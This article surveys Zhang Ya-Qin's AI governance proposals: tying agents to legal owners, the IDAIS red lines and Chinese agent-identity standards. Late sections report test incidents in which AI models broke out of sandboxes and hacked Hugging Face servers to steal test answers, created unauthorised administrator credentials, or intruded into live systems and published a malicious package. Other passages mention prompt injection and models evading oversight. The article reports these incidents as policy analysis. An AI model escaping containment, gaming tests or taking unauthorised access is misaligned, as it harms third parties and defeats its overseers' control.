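# Zhang Ya-Qin's proposals for AI red lines and agent traceability

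## Who Zhang Ya-Qin is and what he proposes

Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤, born in 1966) is a Chinese-American computer scientist who ran research for Microsoft in Asia, served as president of the search company Baidu, and now holds a chair at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In 2024 he proposed a short programme for governing advanced artificial intelligence. Developers would label AI agents and link each one to a person or company responsible for it. Some kinds of AI behaviour would be prohibited, and organisations that fund large models would spend at least a tenth of that money studying the risks. The fullest version is Zhang (2024), *人工智能发展的一些观点* ("Some views on the development of artificial intelligence"), a paper of a few pages dated 6 June 2024.

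The terms "red line" and "AI agent" (智能体) recur throughout the programme. A red line is something no AI system may do or be able to do, whatever the benefit. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks by itself, using software tools or a physical body. Zhang uses the Chinese word for agent more loosely. In another 2024 text, which Tsinghua AIR published, he applies it to ChatGPT and even to the human brain. In the June paper he applies it to "digital humans", the computer-generated presenters common on Chinese video platforms. Such loose usage is harmless in a speech but would cause problems in a regulation that applied to every agent.

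### From Microsoft to Tsinghua

Zhang spent 16 years at Microsoft, where he headed the Beijing laboratory Microsoft Research Asia and later chaired Microsoft China. He was president of Baidu from September 2014 to October 2019, and his duties there included autonomous driving and cloud computing, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's staff biography, *YA-QIN ZHANG*. The World Economic Forum's *Ya-Qin Zhang* states that he has chaired the industry alliance around Apollo, Baidu's open platform for self-driving cars, since 2018. In 2020 he and the computer scientist Wei-Ying Ma founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). An early Tsinghua AIR newsletter describes the institute's mission as using AI to upgrade industry and advance society.

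Zhang is no longer AIR's dean, although China Daily's *Asia turns a new leaf in its AI ascent* (2026) still gave him that title in April 2026. Yang Liu, a specialist in natural language processing, has held the post since 2025, according to Tsinghua AIR's *About Dean*. Tsinghua AIR's *Research Team* lists Zhang as Chair Professor of AI Science and founding dean.

### What he expects from AI, and what he fears

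Zhang promotes AI as well as writing about its risks. China Daily credits him with coining "AI+", the idea of building AI into every industry, at the Boao Forum a decade ago, and the Chinese government used the phrase in its annual work report in 2024. In the June paper, Zhang predicted an AI industry a hundred times the size of the one that grew up around the personal computer. He also expected general AI, meaning systems that match human abilities in all areas, within 15 to 20 years. He predicted three stages, with machines passing a "new Turing test" in language, images, sound and video within five years, in the physical world within ten, and in biology within twenty. He includes brain-computer interfaces and drug making in biology, along with the human body.

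His account of risk climbs the same ladder. At the China Development Forum in Beijing on 24 March 2024 he called the dangers of current models manageable but expected them to grow quickly as AI moved from information into physical and then biological systems. Yicai reported three layers:

- errors and false information, while AI stays inside software;
- a larger set of dangers once people connect the software to robots, drones and brain-computer interfaces;
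- the dangers that come with wide use of AI in economic, financial and military systems.

He divided the layers of risk differently in the text that Tsinghua AIR published the same year. The first layer was faked voices and video, such as imitations of Joe Biden and Donald Trump during the American election campaign. He merged physical, biological, financial and military uses into one layer, in which a model might escape control or fall into the wrong hands. The top layer was existential risk, which he compared with nuclear weapons and pandemics. He also rejected the view, common among engineers, that governments should wait to regulate the technology until developers have finished it. By then, he argued, it might be too late.

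By late 2025 his warnings had become sharper. In *抓住人工智能大机遇* ("Seizing the great opportunity of AI"), an editorial for the journal 科技导报 (*Science & Technology Review*), Zhang (2025) wrote that the risk of malicious use in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields had risen from "low" to "medium". He named no assessor and gave no evidence for the change, so the rating is best read as his own judgement. He also wrote that models deceive people, evade their constraints and resist human supervision, and he thought these problems were most visible when new versions were released. He worried about agents because their behaviour is hard to predict and one failure can set off others, especially when they control critical infrastructure or take part in scientific research. He added that the world's capacity to respond was weakening because regulation lagged behind the technology and geopolitics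 hindered cooperation.

Deception and runaway agents need no robot body, and they fit the ladder badly. The danger that Zhang and his fellow scientists treated as most pressing when they met in London in April 2026 also fits it badly. According to the statement reproduced in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they expected groups with minimal resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. This harm, done by software to software, is on the bottom rung, and it had arrived before the biological one. The ladder still describes how much damage a failure can do, but using it as a timetable would have put the precautions in the wrong order.

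His forecast for driverless cars has also changed. In June 2024 Zhang expected driverless vehicles to have their "ChatGPT moment" in 2025, when they would match an experienced human driver in a large city with complicated traffic. He expected a tenth of new cars sold in 2030 to be capable of Level 4 driving, in which the car needs no human driver within set conditions. In the editorial he kept the forecast for sales but moved the breakthrough to around 2030 and called it a "DeepSeek moment", after the Chinese AI company. He gave no new date for general AI, although he reported that the length of the tasks AI can handle was doubling every seven months. In April 2026 China Daily quoted him as expecting that year to be the first year of AI agents.

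### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Some of the views attributed to Zhang come from statements he signed with others. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are closed meetings of Chinese and Western scientists, joined by specialists in law and policy, and each ends in a consensus statement. Zhang convened the first in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The Safe AI Forum, co-founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, organises the series and, according to IDAIS, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories.

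| Meeting | Date and place | Main point of the statement | Did Zhang sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023, Ditchley Park | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance | Yes |
| Beijing | 10-11 March 2024, Aman Summer Palace | Red lines for AI development | Yes |
| Venice | 5-8 September 2024, Casa dei Tre Oci | AI safety as a global public good | Records differ |
| Shanghai | 22-25 July 2025 | Deception by AI systems, and red lines that outsiders can verify | Yes |
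| London | 17-19 April 2026, Royal Society | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Yes |

IDAIS's own records conflict on whether Zhang signed the Venice statement. Its biographical entries mark him as a signatory, and its summary of the meeting lists him as a participant, but the list of names under the statement in *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* omits him. An oversight seems more likely than a refusal, since he signed statements before and after Venice. The same site lists him under the Shanghai statement, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) includes him among the London signatories.

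In Oxford, the scientists started with what advanced AI might one day do. In Shanghai, they wrote that some systems already showed both the ability and the inclination to undermine their creators' controls. *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety consultancy Concordia AI, took this as a sign of greater urgency, though it described much of the rest of the Shanghai text as familiar. In London, the scientists turned to what criminals and terrorists could do with AI.

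The statements are not binding, so their influence depends on who signs them. Signatories come from companies as well as universities. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, and a researcher at the American company Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, the scientists presented their text to senior Chinese officials. IDAIS, which organised the meetings, reports that the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic.

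### The five recommendations

The June 2024 paper is Zhang's alone. In it Zhang made five recommendations, in this order:

1. Sort large models into grades, and give the most capable ones, known as frontier models, limits for each setting in which people use them and a system of evaluation.
2. Practise entity mapping (实体映射): mark AI-made content and artificial personas as such, and link every robot or other subordinate agent to a person or company that bears responsibility for it.
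3. Put more than 10% of investment in large models into research on their risks. This safety share would apply to companies, national foundations and research institutions.
4. Draw red lines. Zhang spelled out two, against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval and against AI that seeks power, and let the list trail off in an ellipsis. Both come from the Beijing statement of three months earlier.
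5. Build international cooperation, with joint laboratories, common technical standards and a mechanism for coordination between governments.

Zhang proposed grading AI systems, with the grade determining how far his other recommendations apply. In the text that Tsinghua AIR published, he said that ordinary models need little regulation, but that a model like Sora, OpenAI's video generator, must be regulated. He wanted compulsory registration for systems above certain capability thresholds, including open-source copies and derivatives, so that governments could anticipate new risks. He also proposed limits based on where AI is used, giving medicine and self-driving cars as examples of settings that need strict safety standards, even when the software is not very capable.

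He did not say where the grades begin or who assigns them. He asked for evaluation of safety and reliability as well as performance, but the measures he listed were accuracy, response speed, resource consumption and privacy protection. A buyer would check those in any software product, and none of them would show whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The London signatories came closer to a working design. In the text that Tsinghua AIR reproduced, they proposed thresholds of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. A legal compact would back these thresholds, rather than voluntary promises alone. For biology, they suggested tiers of oversight modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and early access for the authorities, so that developers would not be the only judges of their own systems.

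Zhang said little about international coordination, and his examples, data privacy and security, are the less contentious ones. He did not say how one country could check that another was keeping to a red line. Scientists at the dialogues have gone further on that point. In Venice they asked for funding for verification research, and in Shanghai they proposed an international body to coordinate standards and checks.

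Governments have meanwhile set up their own channels. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation, Concordia AI reported. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Only one of the three aims that Chinese state media announced for it in 2025 concerned governance; the other two concerned innovation and closing the gap between rich and poor countries. The United States and China, the two countries the London signatories named, began a dialogue on AI in September 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #82* (2026). These steps at least qualify Zhang's gloomy account of global governance from a year earlier.

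Zhang presented his recommendations as a list, without deriving one from another, but they depend on each other. Grading identifies the models that deserve close supervision. Entity mapping gives the supervisor someone to hold accountable for what such a model does, and red lines cover conduct so dangerous that holding someone accountable afterwards would be little use. These measures depend on tests, which researchers still have to develop and improve, to grade models and determine whether they can copy themselves. The safety share is meant to pay for those tests. Coordination makes developers less tempted to move wherever the rules are loosest.

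In the June paper, Zhang named no authority to run the scheme and no penalty for a company that ignores it. Entity mapping is the closest he comes to proposing a means of enforcement, because it would at least let a court or regulator identify whom to pursue.

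## Labelling agents and tying each one to a legal owner

The June 2024 paper covers entity mapping in two short bullet points. In the first, Zhang proposed labelling digital humans and other AI-made agents, and compared this to labelling advertisements. The second is about responsibility, and its heading limits it to "physical and biological subordinate agents". Zhang called a robot a subordinate (从属体) that must map to a principal (主体), which can be any legal entity.

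Taken literally, these proposals label digital presenters and tie robots to an owner, but they don't cover an agent that is only software, such as one that moves money between accounts. Zhang seems to have closed this gap at the Boao Forum for Asia on 25 March 2026. According to the headline of GMT8 Press' *Zhang Yaqin* (2026), he said there that all agents must have clear responsible parties. This evidence is thin, because GMT8 Press is an aggregator and the article itself covers only technical trends. China Daily's *Enterprises play key role in innovation* (2026) reports that he described agents at the same forum as a driver of industrial change, but it doesn't mention responsibility. Still, the remark is a natural extension of what he wrote in 2024, and there is no particular reason to doubt it.

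Zhang has called for powerful models to be registered, as does the Beijing statement. Neither the June paper nor his 2025 editorial mentions a register of agents. Mapping agents to owners would still require one, because a link recorded only in the owner's files would not help a stranger harmed by the agent.

### Five measures in one transaction

People discussing agents often treat labelling, registration, identity checks, traceability and legal liability as the same thing, although each needs something different. Suppose an office manager tells a purchasing agent to buy five chairs, and the agent orders 500 from an online shop.

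| Measure | What it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | A mark on the agent's messages, and someone with a duty to attach it | The shop knows that software placed the order, but not whose software |
| Registration | A trusted record-keeper, a unique code, proof of ownership, and an update whenever the agent changes hands | The shop can look up the code, but an impostor could have copied it |
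| Identity check | A credential that the agent presents and the shop can verify | The shop knows whose agent it is, but not what the manager authorised |
| Traceability | Matching records of the instruction, the model version, the permissions and each step | An investigator can see where five became 500, but not who must pay |
| Legal liability | A rule that assigns the loss, and a court to apply it | The shop has a claim, but the other side may have no money |

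Labels are easy to add, but they protect people less once agents act as well as talk. An agent that works through its user's account looks like the user to everyone else. In *当AI开始替你决策，犯错了谁担责* (2026), Xie and Zhao ask whether the person or the algorithm is the operator in such a situation, and they cite a case involving AI that the Guangzhou Internet Court heard in April 2026. Zhong Chun of Jinan University, whom they interviewed, argues that governance must move from controlling content to controlling conduct.

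Identity checks are harder for agents than for ordinary apps. Services usually check an app when someone installs it or logs in. Cui (2026) explains in *当智能体自主行动，信任机制怎么建* ("When agents act on their own, how do we build trust?") that an agent needs checking throughout a task, because its behaviour can drift after it receives valid authorisation. In September 2026, the payments company Ant Group launched APASS, a service based on this principle. It keeps a fixed identity for each agent and separate identities for the running copy and the responsible party. The responsible-party record is close to what Zhang asked for, though Ant built it to make commercial transactions safer.

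### Why a robot is a "subordinate"

One common Chinese word for an AI agent, 智能体, means an intelligent entity and stresses its autonomy, according to DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025). Another, 代理, means a proxy who acts on someone's behalf. Zhang uses 智能体, but he reintroduces the idea of a proxy by calling robots subordinates.

The choice matters legally because Zhang lets the mapping end at any legal entity, which need not be human (a company, for example). If the law made robots legal persons as well, a robot could be mapped to itself, and its manufacturer could leave victims to sue a machine with no assets. A subordinate must always be mapped to another entity. Yu Rui, a researcher at an institute of China's Ministry of Public Security, similarly said that agents in general cannot bear legal liability, so the people, organisations or platforms behind them must, as Li (2026) reported in *自主性不断增强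 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* ("As autonomy grows, how can AI agents stay within safe limits?"). Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory, said in July 2026 that AI can act for people but cannot take responsibility for them, and that people should not hand over authority faster than they can verify what AI does, according to Jiemian News's *周伯文：AI可以代表人行动，但不能代表人负责* (2026).

Others would treat agents as legal actors in their own right. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested the status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, which would then owe compensation for the damage they cause. When nobody made the harmful decision or could have foreseen it, blaming the owner can look arbitrary, and an agent with its own funds or insurance could pay without a search for someone at fault. But a legislature can get the victim the same money by requiring the owner to insure the agent. A fine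 on an agent also changes behaviour only if it hurts whoever controls the agent's money, normally the owner.

Wang Yu, who runs information security at Ant, offers a milder and more convincing version of this view. Wang described agents to Cui as a new 主体 of the digital world, which is the word Zhang reserves for the responsible party. But Wang was talking about identity and permissions, not about who pays damages. An agent can have its own account, limits and log while a person or company remains liable for it.

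### Four hard cases

In February 2026 a company executive connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to a personal mailbox and told it to ask before deleting or archiving anything. During a long task the software compressed its working context, lost that instruction and began deleting emails in bulk. Cui reports that repeated orders to stop did not take effect at once, and the executive shut down the computer by hand.

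Entity mapping achieves little here. Developers of open-source software do not control the copies that others run, so the obvious person to put on record is the user, who is also the victim. Fu Shan, a security specialist at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, thought the deeper fault was that the agent had no identity of its own. If a mail service cannot tell the agent's actions from the executive's, it can hardly give the agent narrower permissions or reverse what the agent has done. This is a good argument for separate identities, but the protection would come from the narrower permissions, and someone would still have to set them. Li reports a similar accident at Tsinghua, where a student asked an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside an isolated test environment. The agent instead tried it on the student's work computer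 and wiped the data, so tracing the agent to its owner would again have led to the victim.

When a robot injures a warehouse worker, many companies may be responsible. *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（五）：生态治理* (2026), by Chen, Yuan and Li of the law firm Han Kun, describes how companies divide the work. One builds the body, another supplies the model, a cloud service runs it and an integrator installs the robot, while the customer may decide what the robot can touch. Perhaps none of them understands the whole system. An accident can also have several causes, such as a model update that changed what the robot recognises and an integrator who removed a safety threshold.

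The lawyers would assign liability according to control. A company that cannot update the model should not have the sole duty to repair it, while one that can override safety limits remotely should answer for approvals, records and the response to accidents. They reject placing all liability on one party. Naming a single principal, as Zhang proposes, is therefore useful for directing claims but not for dividing blame. The register could name the operator, the injured worker could claim from the operator, and the operator could recover money from the other companies. To recover that money, the operator would need evidence that is spread across the companies. The lawyers advise them to agree, before work starts, on who keeps which records, in what format and for how long.

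When agents use other agents, responsibility can be hard to assign even if every owner is on record. If a software travel agent uses a booking agent, which in turn uses a payment agent, and the traveller is charged twice, the traveller can look up all three owners and still not know which one to pursue. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering raised this problem at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2026. He said that agents, unlike apps, keep learning and changing and may call on other agents, which complicates supervision and the assignment of responsibility (Science and Technology Daily, *智能互联网让智能体既“连得通”又“信得过”*, 2026).

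Wu's remedy, which Cui describes in *智能体进入“联网时代”？* (2026) ("Are agents entering the network age?"), is to verify agents before a task, audit their behaviour during it and gather evidence afterwards. In the traveller's case, this would work only if each agent passed on a record of its authority, so that the payment agent could show whom it paid for and how much it was allowed to spend. Where such records are missing, the law could make the first agent's owner responsible to outsiders, much as a main contractor is responsible for its subcontractors. There is little practice to learn from so far, as Ao Li, a vice-president of CAICT, told Cui that connections between different companies' agents were still in technical trials.

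If an attacker hijacks an agent, the register that ties the agent to its legal owner will lead to the victim. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, lists stolen credentials and impersonation among the risks of agents. An attacker may not need to steal credentials, because instructions hidden in a web page or document can lead an agent to work for the attacker under its real identity and pass every identity check. Police do not treat a stolen car's number plate as proof of who was driving. Courts could likewise presume that an agent's owner is responsible but let the owner rebut this, though an owner without logs would struggle to do so. An owner who had neglected basic security might still deserve to bear part of the loss.

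### Objections to the mapping

The cost depends on what counts as an agent. In a speech in November 2025, Zhang predicted that every person or device would have agents. Wang Xiaoyun, chief scientist of China Mobile, told the Wuzhen meeting that networks might have to connect hundreds of billions or even trillions of people, machines, agents and other items. Registering every short-lived copy of an agent would be impractical. Registering each product and its operator would require fewer entries, and governments could reserve the stricter checks for fields such as medicine and finance. Ao Li expects that a public system for registering and finding agents would make it cheaper for companies to connect them.

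Privacy is a more serious concern. Detailed logs combined with a register of owners would show what people buy, whom they write to and what they ask for. The Han Kun lawyers warn that more logging is not always better, and they would base how much companies keep on the level of risk. A register could also show the public only a code and provide the owner's name to a court or regulator on request. This would protect people's privacy from each other better than from the state. Zhang did not say in the June paper who should have access.

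Criminals will not register their agents, and foreign owners may be out of reach. A register can still limit what an unidentified agent can do, because banks can refuse its payment instructions and shops can refuse its orders. It does nothing against attackers who don't need anyone's consent, such as those who use agents to break into computer networks. Foreign agents are easier to deal with if countries recognise each other's codes, but Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* warns that incompatible Chinese and American systems could fragment the global AI environment.

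Tracing also begins only after harm has occurred. The prospect of liability may make owners more careful, but it cannot restrain an agent that its owner does not understand, and no owner could pay for a catastrophe. Entity mapping is therefore suited to losses that a court can remedy. Zhang relied on red lines for catastrophic risks.

### What China has built since

Chinese agencies, standards bodies and companies have since worked on agent identity. Their schemes resemble Zhang's mapping, but that is no evidence that he influenced them. They had their own practical reason for the work, because agents from different vendors often could not work together or establish each other's identity.

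On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a policy document on agents, the *Implementation Opinions*. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* describes "rules" that "mandate" human oversight, and a planned national platform that will give agents digital IDs. The full translation that Geopolitechs published uses weaker wording. In it, the agencies intend to "explore" registration platforms, as well as blockchain and similar technology for traceable records of what agents do in key settings. They also want clear boundaries between decisions that only users may take, those that need a user's authorisation and those that agents may take alone.

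The document sets a direction for officials and leaves most company duties to later rules. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where agents may operate and to apply filing requirements, testing and product recalls. Office and entertainment agents face mainly self-assessment, information reporting and industry rules. The information that the agencies want the proposed platforms to record includes developers, deployment methods, interfaces and certificates. Unlike Zhang, the agencies do not mention recording the person or company that runs a particular agent. In the OpenClaw case, a platform entry would have identified the software's developers, who had no control over the executive's copy.

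In July 2026, Chinese standards officials presented GB/Z 185-2026, a set of seven national standards for connecting agents, at a meeting in Beijing. The standards cover identity codes and identity management, as well as how agents describe their abilities, find one another and use tools. The organisers had by then issued more than 2,000 identity codes, according to China Net's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) ("ID cards for AI"). China Net calls the standards "guiding", and the Z in their number marks them as guidance, so companies don't have to follow them unless a law or contract requires it.

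TC260 published its framework in September 2026 to build "practical consensus", so it is advisory too. The committee wants separate safety responsibilities for model developers, service providers and users. It also warns that unclear responsibility for robots can leave accident victims with no basis for a claim. In the same month, Ant and other organisations began drafting two industry standards under the Cybersecurity Association of China. The first covers an agent's identity, whom it represents and what it may do, and would have its permissions withdrawn when a task ends. The second covers monitoring agents while they run.

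Twenty organisations, including CAICT, Huawei, Tencent, Ant, Alibaba and Douyin, launched a voluntary self-discipline pact at Wuzhen on 4 November 2026. Cui reports that its eight measures include work on registering agents, looking up their codes, and emergency cut-offs for abnormal behaviour. A platform for registering agent identities and resolving them across different systems was also launched at the forum.

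Binding law already exists for labelling and liability. Since September 2025, a Chinese regulation has required labels on AI-generated content. The Han Kun lawyers point out that companies cannot use contracts to escape their legal liability for defective products, injuries and breaches of data security. Someone harmed by an agent can therefore sue without any register, but must first find out whose agent it was.

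## Red lines that no AI system should cross

China's premier, Li Qiang, told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024 that AI development needed "a red line that must not be crossed", according to AFP's *China premier says 'red line' needed in AI development* (2024). He did not specify what that line should be. Eight weeks later, at the IDAIS meeting in Beijing, Zhang and 23 other scientists, executives and policy specialists proposed five red lines.

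### The five lines

The wording below comes from IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

| Red line | What the signatories ruled out | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | An AI system able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" | An ability |
| Power seeking | An AI system that takes "actions to unduly increase its power and influence" | Conduct |
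| Assisting weapon development | An AI system that would "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or that breaches the conventions on biological and chemical weapons | An effect on what people can do, and conduct |
| Cyberattacks | An AI system able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | An ability |
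| Deception | An AI system able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross any of the other lines | An ability |

The line on replication covers exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so an AI that trained such a successor would cross it. The line on deception helps enforce the other four, because tests are of little use if a system can mislead the testers. The signatories called the list incomplete and intended to add to it at later meetings.

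The June 2024 paper lists two red lines, on replication and power seeking, followed by an ellipsis. Both follow the Beijing wording almost exactly. Zhang had signed all five Beijing red lines in March, so the ellipsis probably stands for the other three, but the June paper itself lists no limit on helping people make weapons.

Zhang also welcomed self-improving AI in the same paper. The trends he expected included agents that write code, plan their own work and reach a high degree of "self-iteration, upgrading and optimisation". This is consistent with his red line against self-improvement only because he made an exception for improvement that people approve and assist.

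### Who signed, and how officials responded

Besides Bengio and Yao, the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner; Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister; and Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* singled out the signatories from Zhipu AI and ByteDance, who had not previously voiced major concerns about frontier AI.

In *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers report that senior Chinese officials welcomed the red lines, but do not name the officials. The government was more reserved in public. Two weeks later Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, said that AI could threaten humanity's common interests, but Concordia AI found no new official position in his speech.

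*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) quotes Zhang as saying that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a reference for their policies and regulations. He gave no example, and he is not a neutral judge of the dialogues' influence because he co-founded them.

### The enforcement plan

The Beijing signatories proposed to enforce the lines in four steps:

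1. Governments immediately start registering AI models and training runs above set thresholds of computing power or capability. This shows them the most advanced AI within their borders and gives them a way to stop people distributing or running dangerous models.
2. National regulators adopt requirements that match an agreed global standard.
3. International auditors check each country's rules, and access to global markets depends on passing the audit.
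4. Developers show convincingly that their systems will not cross a line, using rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

The signatories also wanted international institutions with enforcement powers, tests for each red line before any model came close to it, and a third of AI research budgets spent on safety.

The main sanction in this plan is loss of market access, which puts pressure on governments. A company in a country with weak rules could lose foreign customers however careful it was, which would give it a reason to lobby for stricter rules at home. The plan also puts pressure on companies directly, by requiring developers to show that their models are safe. A regulator could therefore block a model without first showing that it was dangerous.

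The plan does not specify what should happen to a model that has already crossed a line. At their first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023, the scientists wanted any such system shut down immediately, along with all its copies, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). But they had not yet defined any lines. A working treaty would need both the red lines defined in Beijing and the shutdown requirement proposed near Oxford.

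### Abilities, actions and undefined words

A red line can restrict an AI system's abilities or its actions. Regulators can test for an ability before a model is released, and a model with a banned ability breaks the rule even if it has never used it. But dangerous abilities are largely made up of ordinary ones. A model that can rent a server, move files and start a program has much of what it needs to copy itself, and one that finds software flaws for a bank could find them for a thief. A rule against actions avoids restricting these useful abilities, although a regulator may learn of a breach only after the damage is done.

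The signatories also left several important words undefined. "Unduly" is the hardest to define. It could mean "beyond what the responsible person authorised", which would let investigators compare an agent's actions with its permissions. But an agent could then run a national power grid without crossing the line if its owner had agreed.

The word "substantially" in the red line on weapons needs a baseline. In the London statement of April 2026, which Tsinghua AIR reproduced, the scientists wrote that controlled studies had found "substantial virology uplift" when people used AI to write laboratory protocols, compared with using the internet alone. On a strict reading, this does not cross the line, because a protocol is not a weapon design. If substantial help with any necessary step counts, the scientists described a breach, although they did not call it one.

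"Explicit human approval" could mean that a person approves every new model, or that someone once approved a process that produces thousands of models. The signatories also required human assistance, so approval alone is not enough. The word "autonomously" narrows the red line on cyberattacks, because it excludes attacks in which a criminal directs an AI system through each stage.

### Testing the lines on the events of 2026

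AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, under human direction. This does not cross the line on self-improvement if approval means that people decide what to build and when to train it. It is less clear whether it does if approval means that someone must understand each improvement before accepting it, since staff cannot closely read everything the AI writes. A system able to do the whole job alone would also cross the line, even if its developers never let it try. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that China's standards committee TC260 warned in September 2026 of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and called for vigilance about whether it could exceed human control.

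Evaluations of self-replication have given mixed results. Researchers at Fudan University reported in March 2025 that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could copy themselves without human help. A month later Britain's AI Security Institute concluded that models could do many of the component tasks but did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. The 11 systems in the Fudan study crossed the Beijing line as written, because the signatories did not require that a copy be able to survive outside a laboratory, but the British findings suggest that the danger the line was meant to prevent had not yet arrived. Both studies tested models that are weak by the standards of late 2026.

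The clearest test of the red line on cyberattacks came in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws and had switched off some of the usual safeguards. The models had no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in supporting software and used it to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test, according to OpenAI (2026).

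Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. According to Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026), Hugging Face said that the intruder had reached several credentials and some internal datasets, but the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

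The signatories' red line on cyberattacks covers systems "able to" cause serious losses, and on that reading the models crossed it, although this evidence does not show that serious losses occurred. Software that can take over a company's production servers without human guidance can very probably cause serious losses there. These models were trying to get test answers, and the same attack could have done much more damage with a different goal.

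The agents' actions also count as seeking power only if the red line covers power sought as a means to something else. The agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. In a separate test run, another model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the agent had cheated at its task rather than "gone rogue". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair because hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do the task.

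Hobbhahn's view fits the red line on power seeking better. People who worry about power-seeking AI mostly expect it to seek power as a means to another goal, so a red line that excluded such cases would miss the main danger. On this reading, the models crossed the line because they took access that nobody had authorised. They would not have crossed it only if the line were limited to systems that seek power for its own sake, or to power on a much larger scale.

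The red line on deception was probably not crossed. OpenAI's staff misjudged early warnings, but that is different from a model misleading them. Stolen answers would have misled OpenAI about what its models could do, and if models regularly cheated this way without being caught, the word "consistently" in the red line might apply.

Anthropic's case is different because its models did not have to break out. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that three Claude models had broken into the live systems of three organisations. *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests* (Moyo, 2026) reports that a configuration error had left internet access open, although the models had been told the environment was sealed. According to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026), one model reached a production database, another published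 a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

A model that thinks it is taking part in an exercise can hardly be said to seek power in the real world. The red line on cyberattacks, however, has no exception for mistakes. These models carried out real intrusions, so they came close to that line and may have crossed it, depending on how much harm they could have done. The reported effects do not include serious losses.

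### What the later meetings added

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a meeting of scientists in Venice in September 2024, proposed a way to enforce red lines. Early-warning thresholds would be set at levels of capability that suggest a model may be close to crossing one. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. For models above them, developers would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it. Monitoring would continue after release, and a model would shut down automatically if it ran in conditions its safety case did not cover.

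The Venice signatories also wanted national safety authorities to prepare for emergencies together by agreeing on incident reports, contingency plans and "tripwires", which are warning signs that trigger a response decided in advance. Axios reported that on 27 June 2026, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents, and on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. A tripwire might have helped by requiring them to stop it.

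In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists turned to misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend. They called for verifiable red lines on actions that AI must never take, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. This shifts the emphasis from what AI systems can do to what they actually do, which makes a breach easier to recognise but gives less warning. The scientists also asked for research into systems that are safe by design, so that developers would not have to add safeguards afterwards.

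The London statement departs further from the Beijing approach. Its signatories wrote that frontier systems could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. They proposed to control who can use such abilities, rather than demand that no AI have them. Developers would give trusted defenders early access so they could repair flaws before a wider release, and would check the identity of people who use the most capable models.

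For biology, the London signatories wanted to restrict the most dangerous capabilities to vetted users, such as researchers at approved institutions. They suggested removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of models that anyone can download, because developers cannot recall those models after release. They also called for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, which would make it harder to turn a design into a pathogen. These controls are more practical than a ban on abilities that already exist, but they are also a retreat, because the Beijing signatories had wanted tests ready before models came near the lines. For cyberattacks, governments did not have the tests ready in time.

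### Objections

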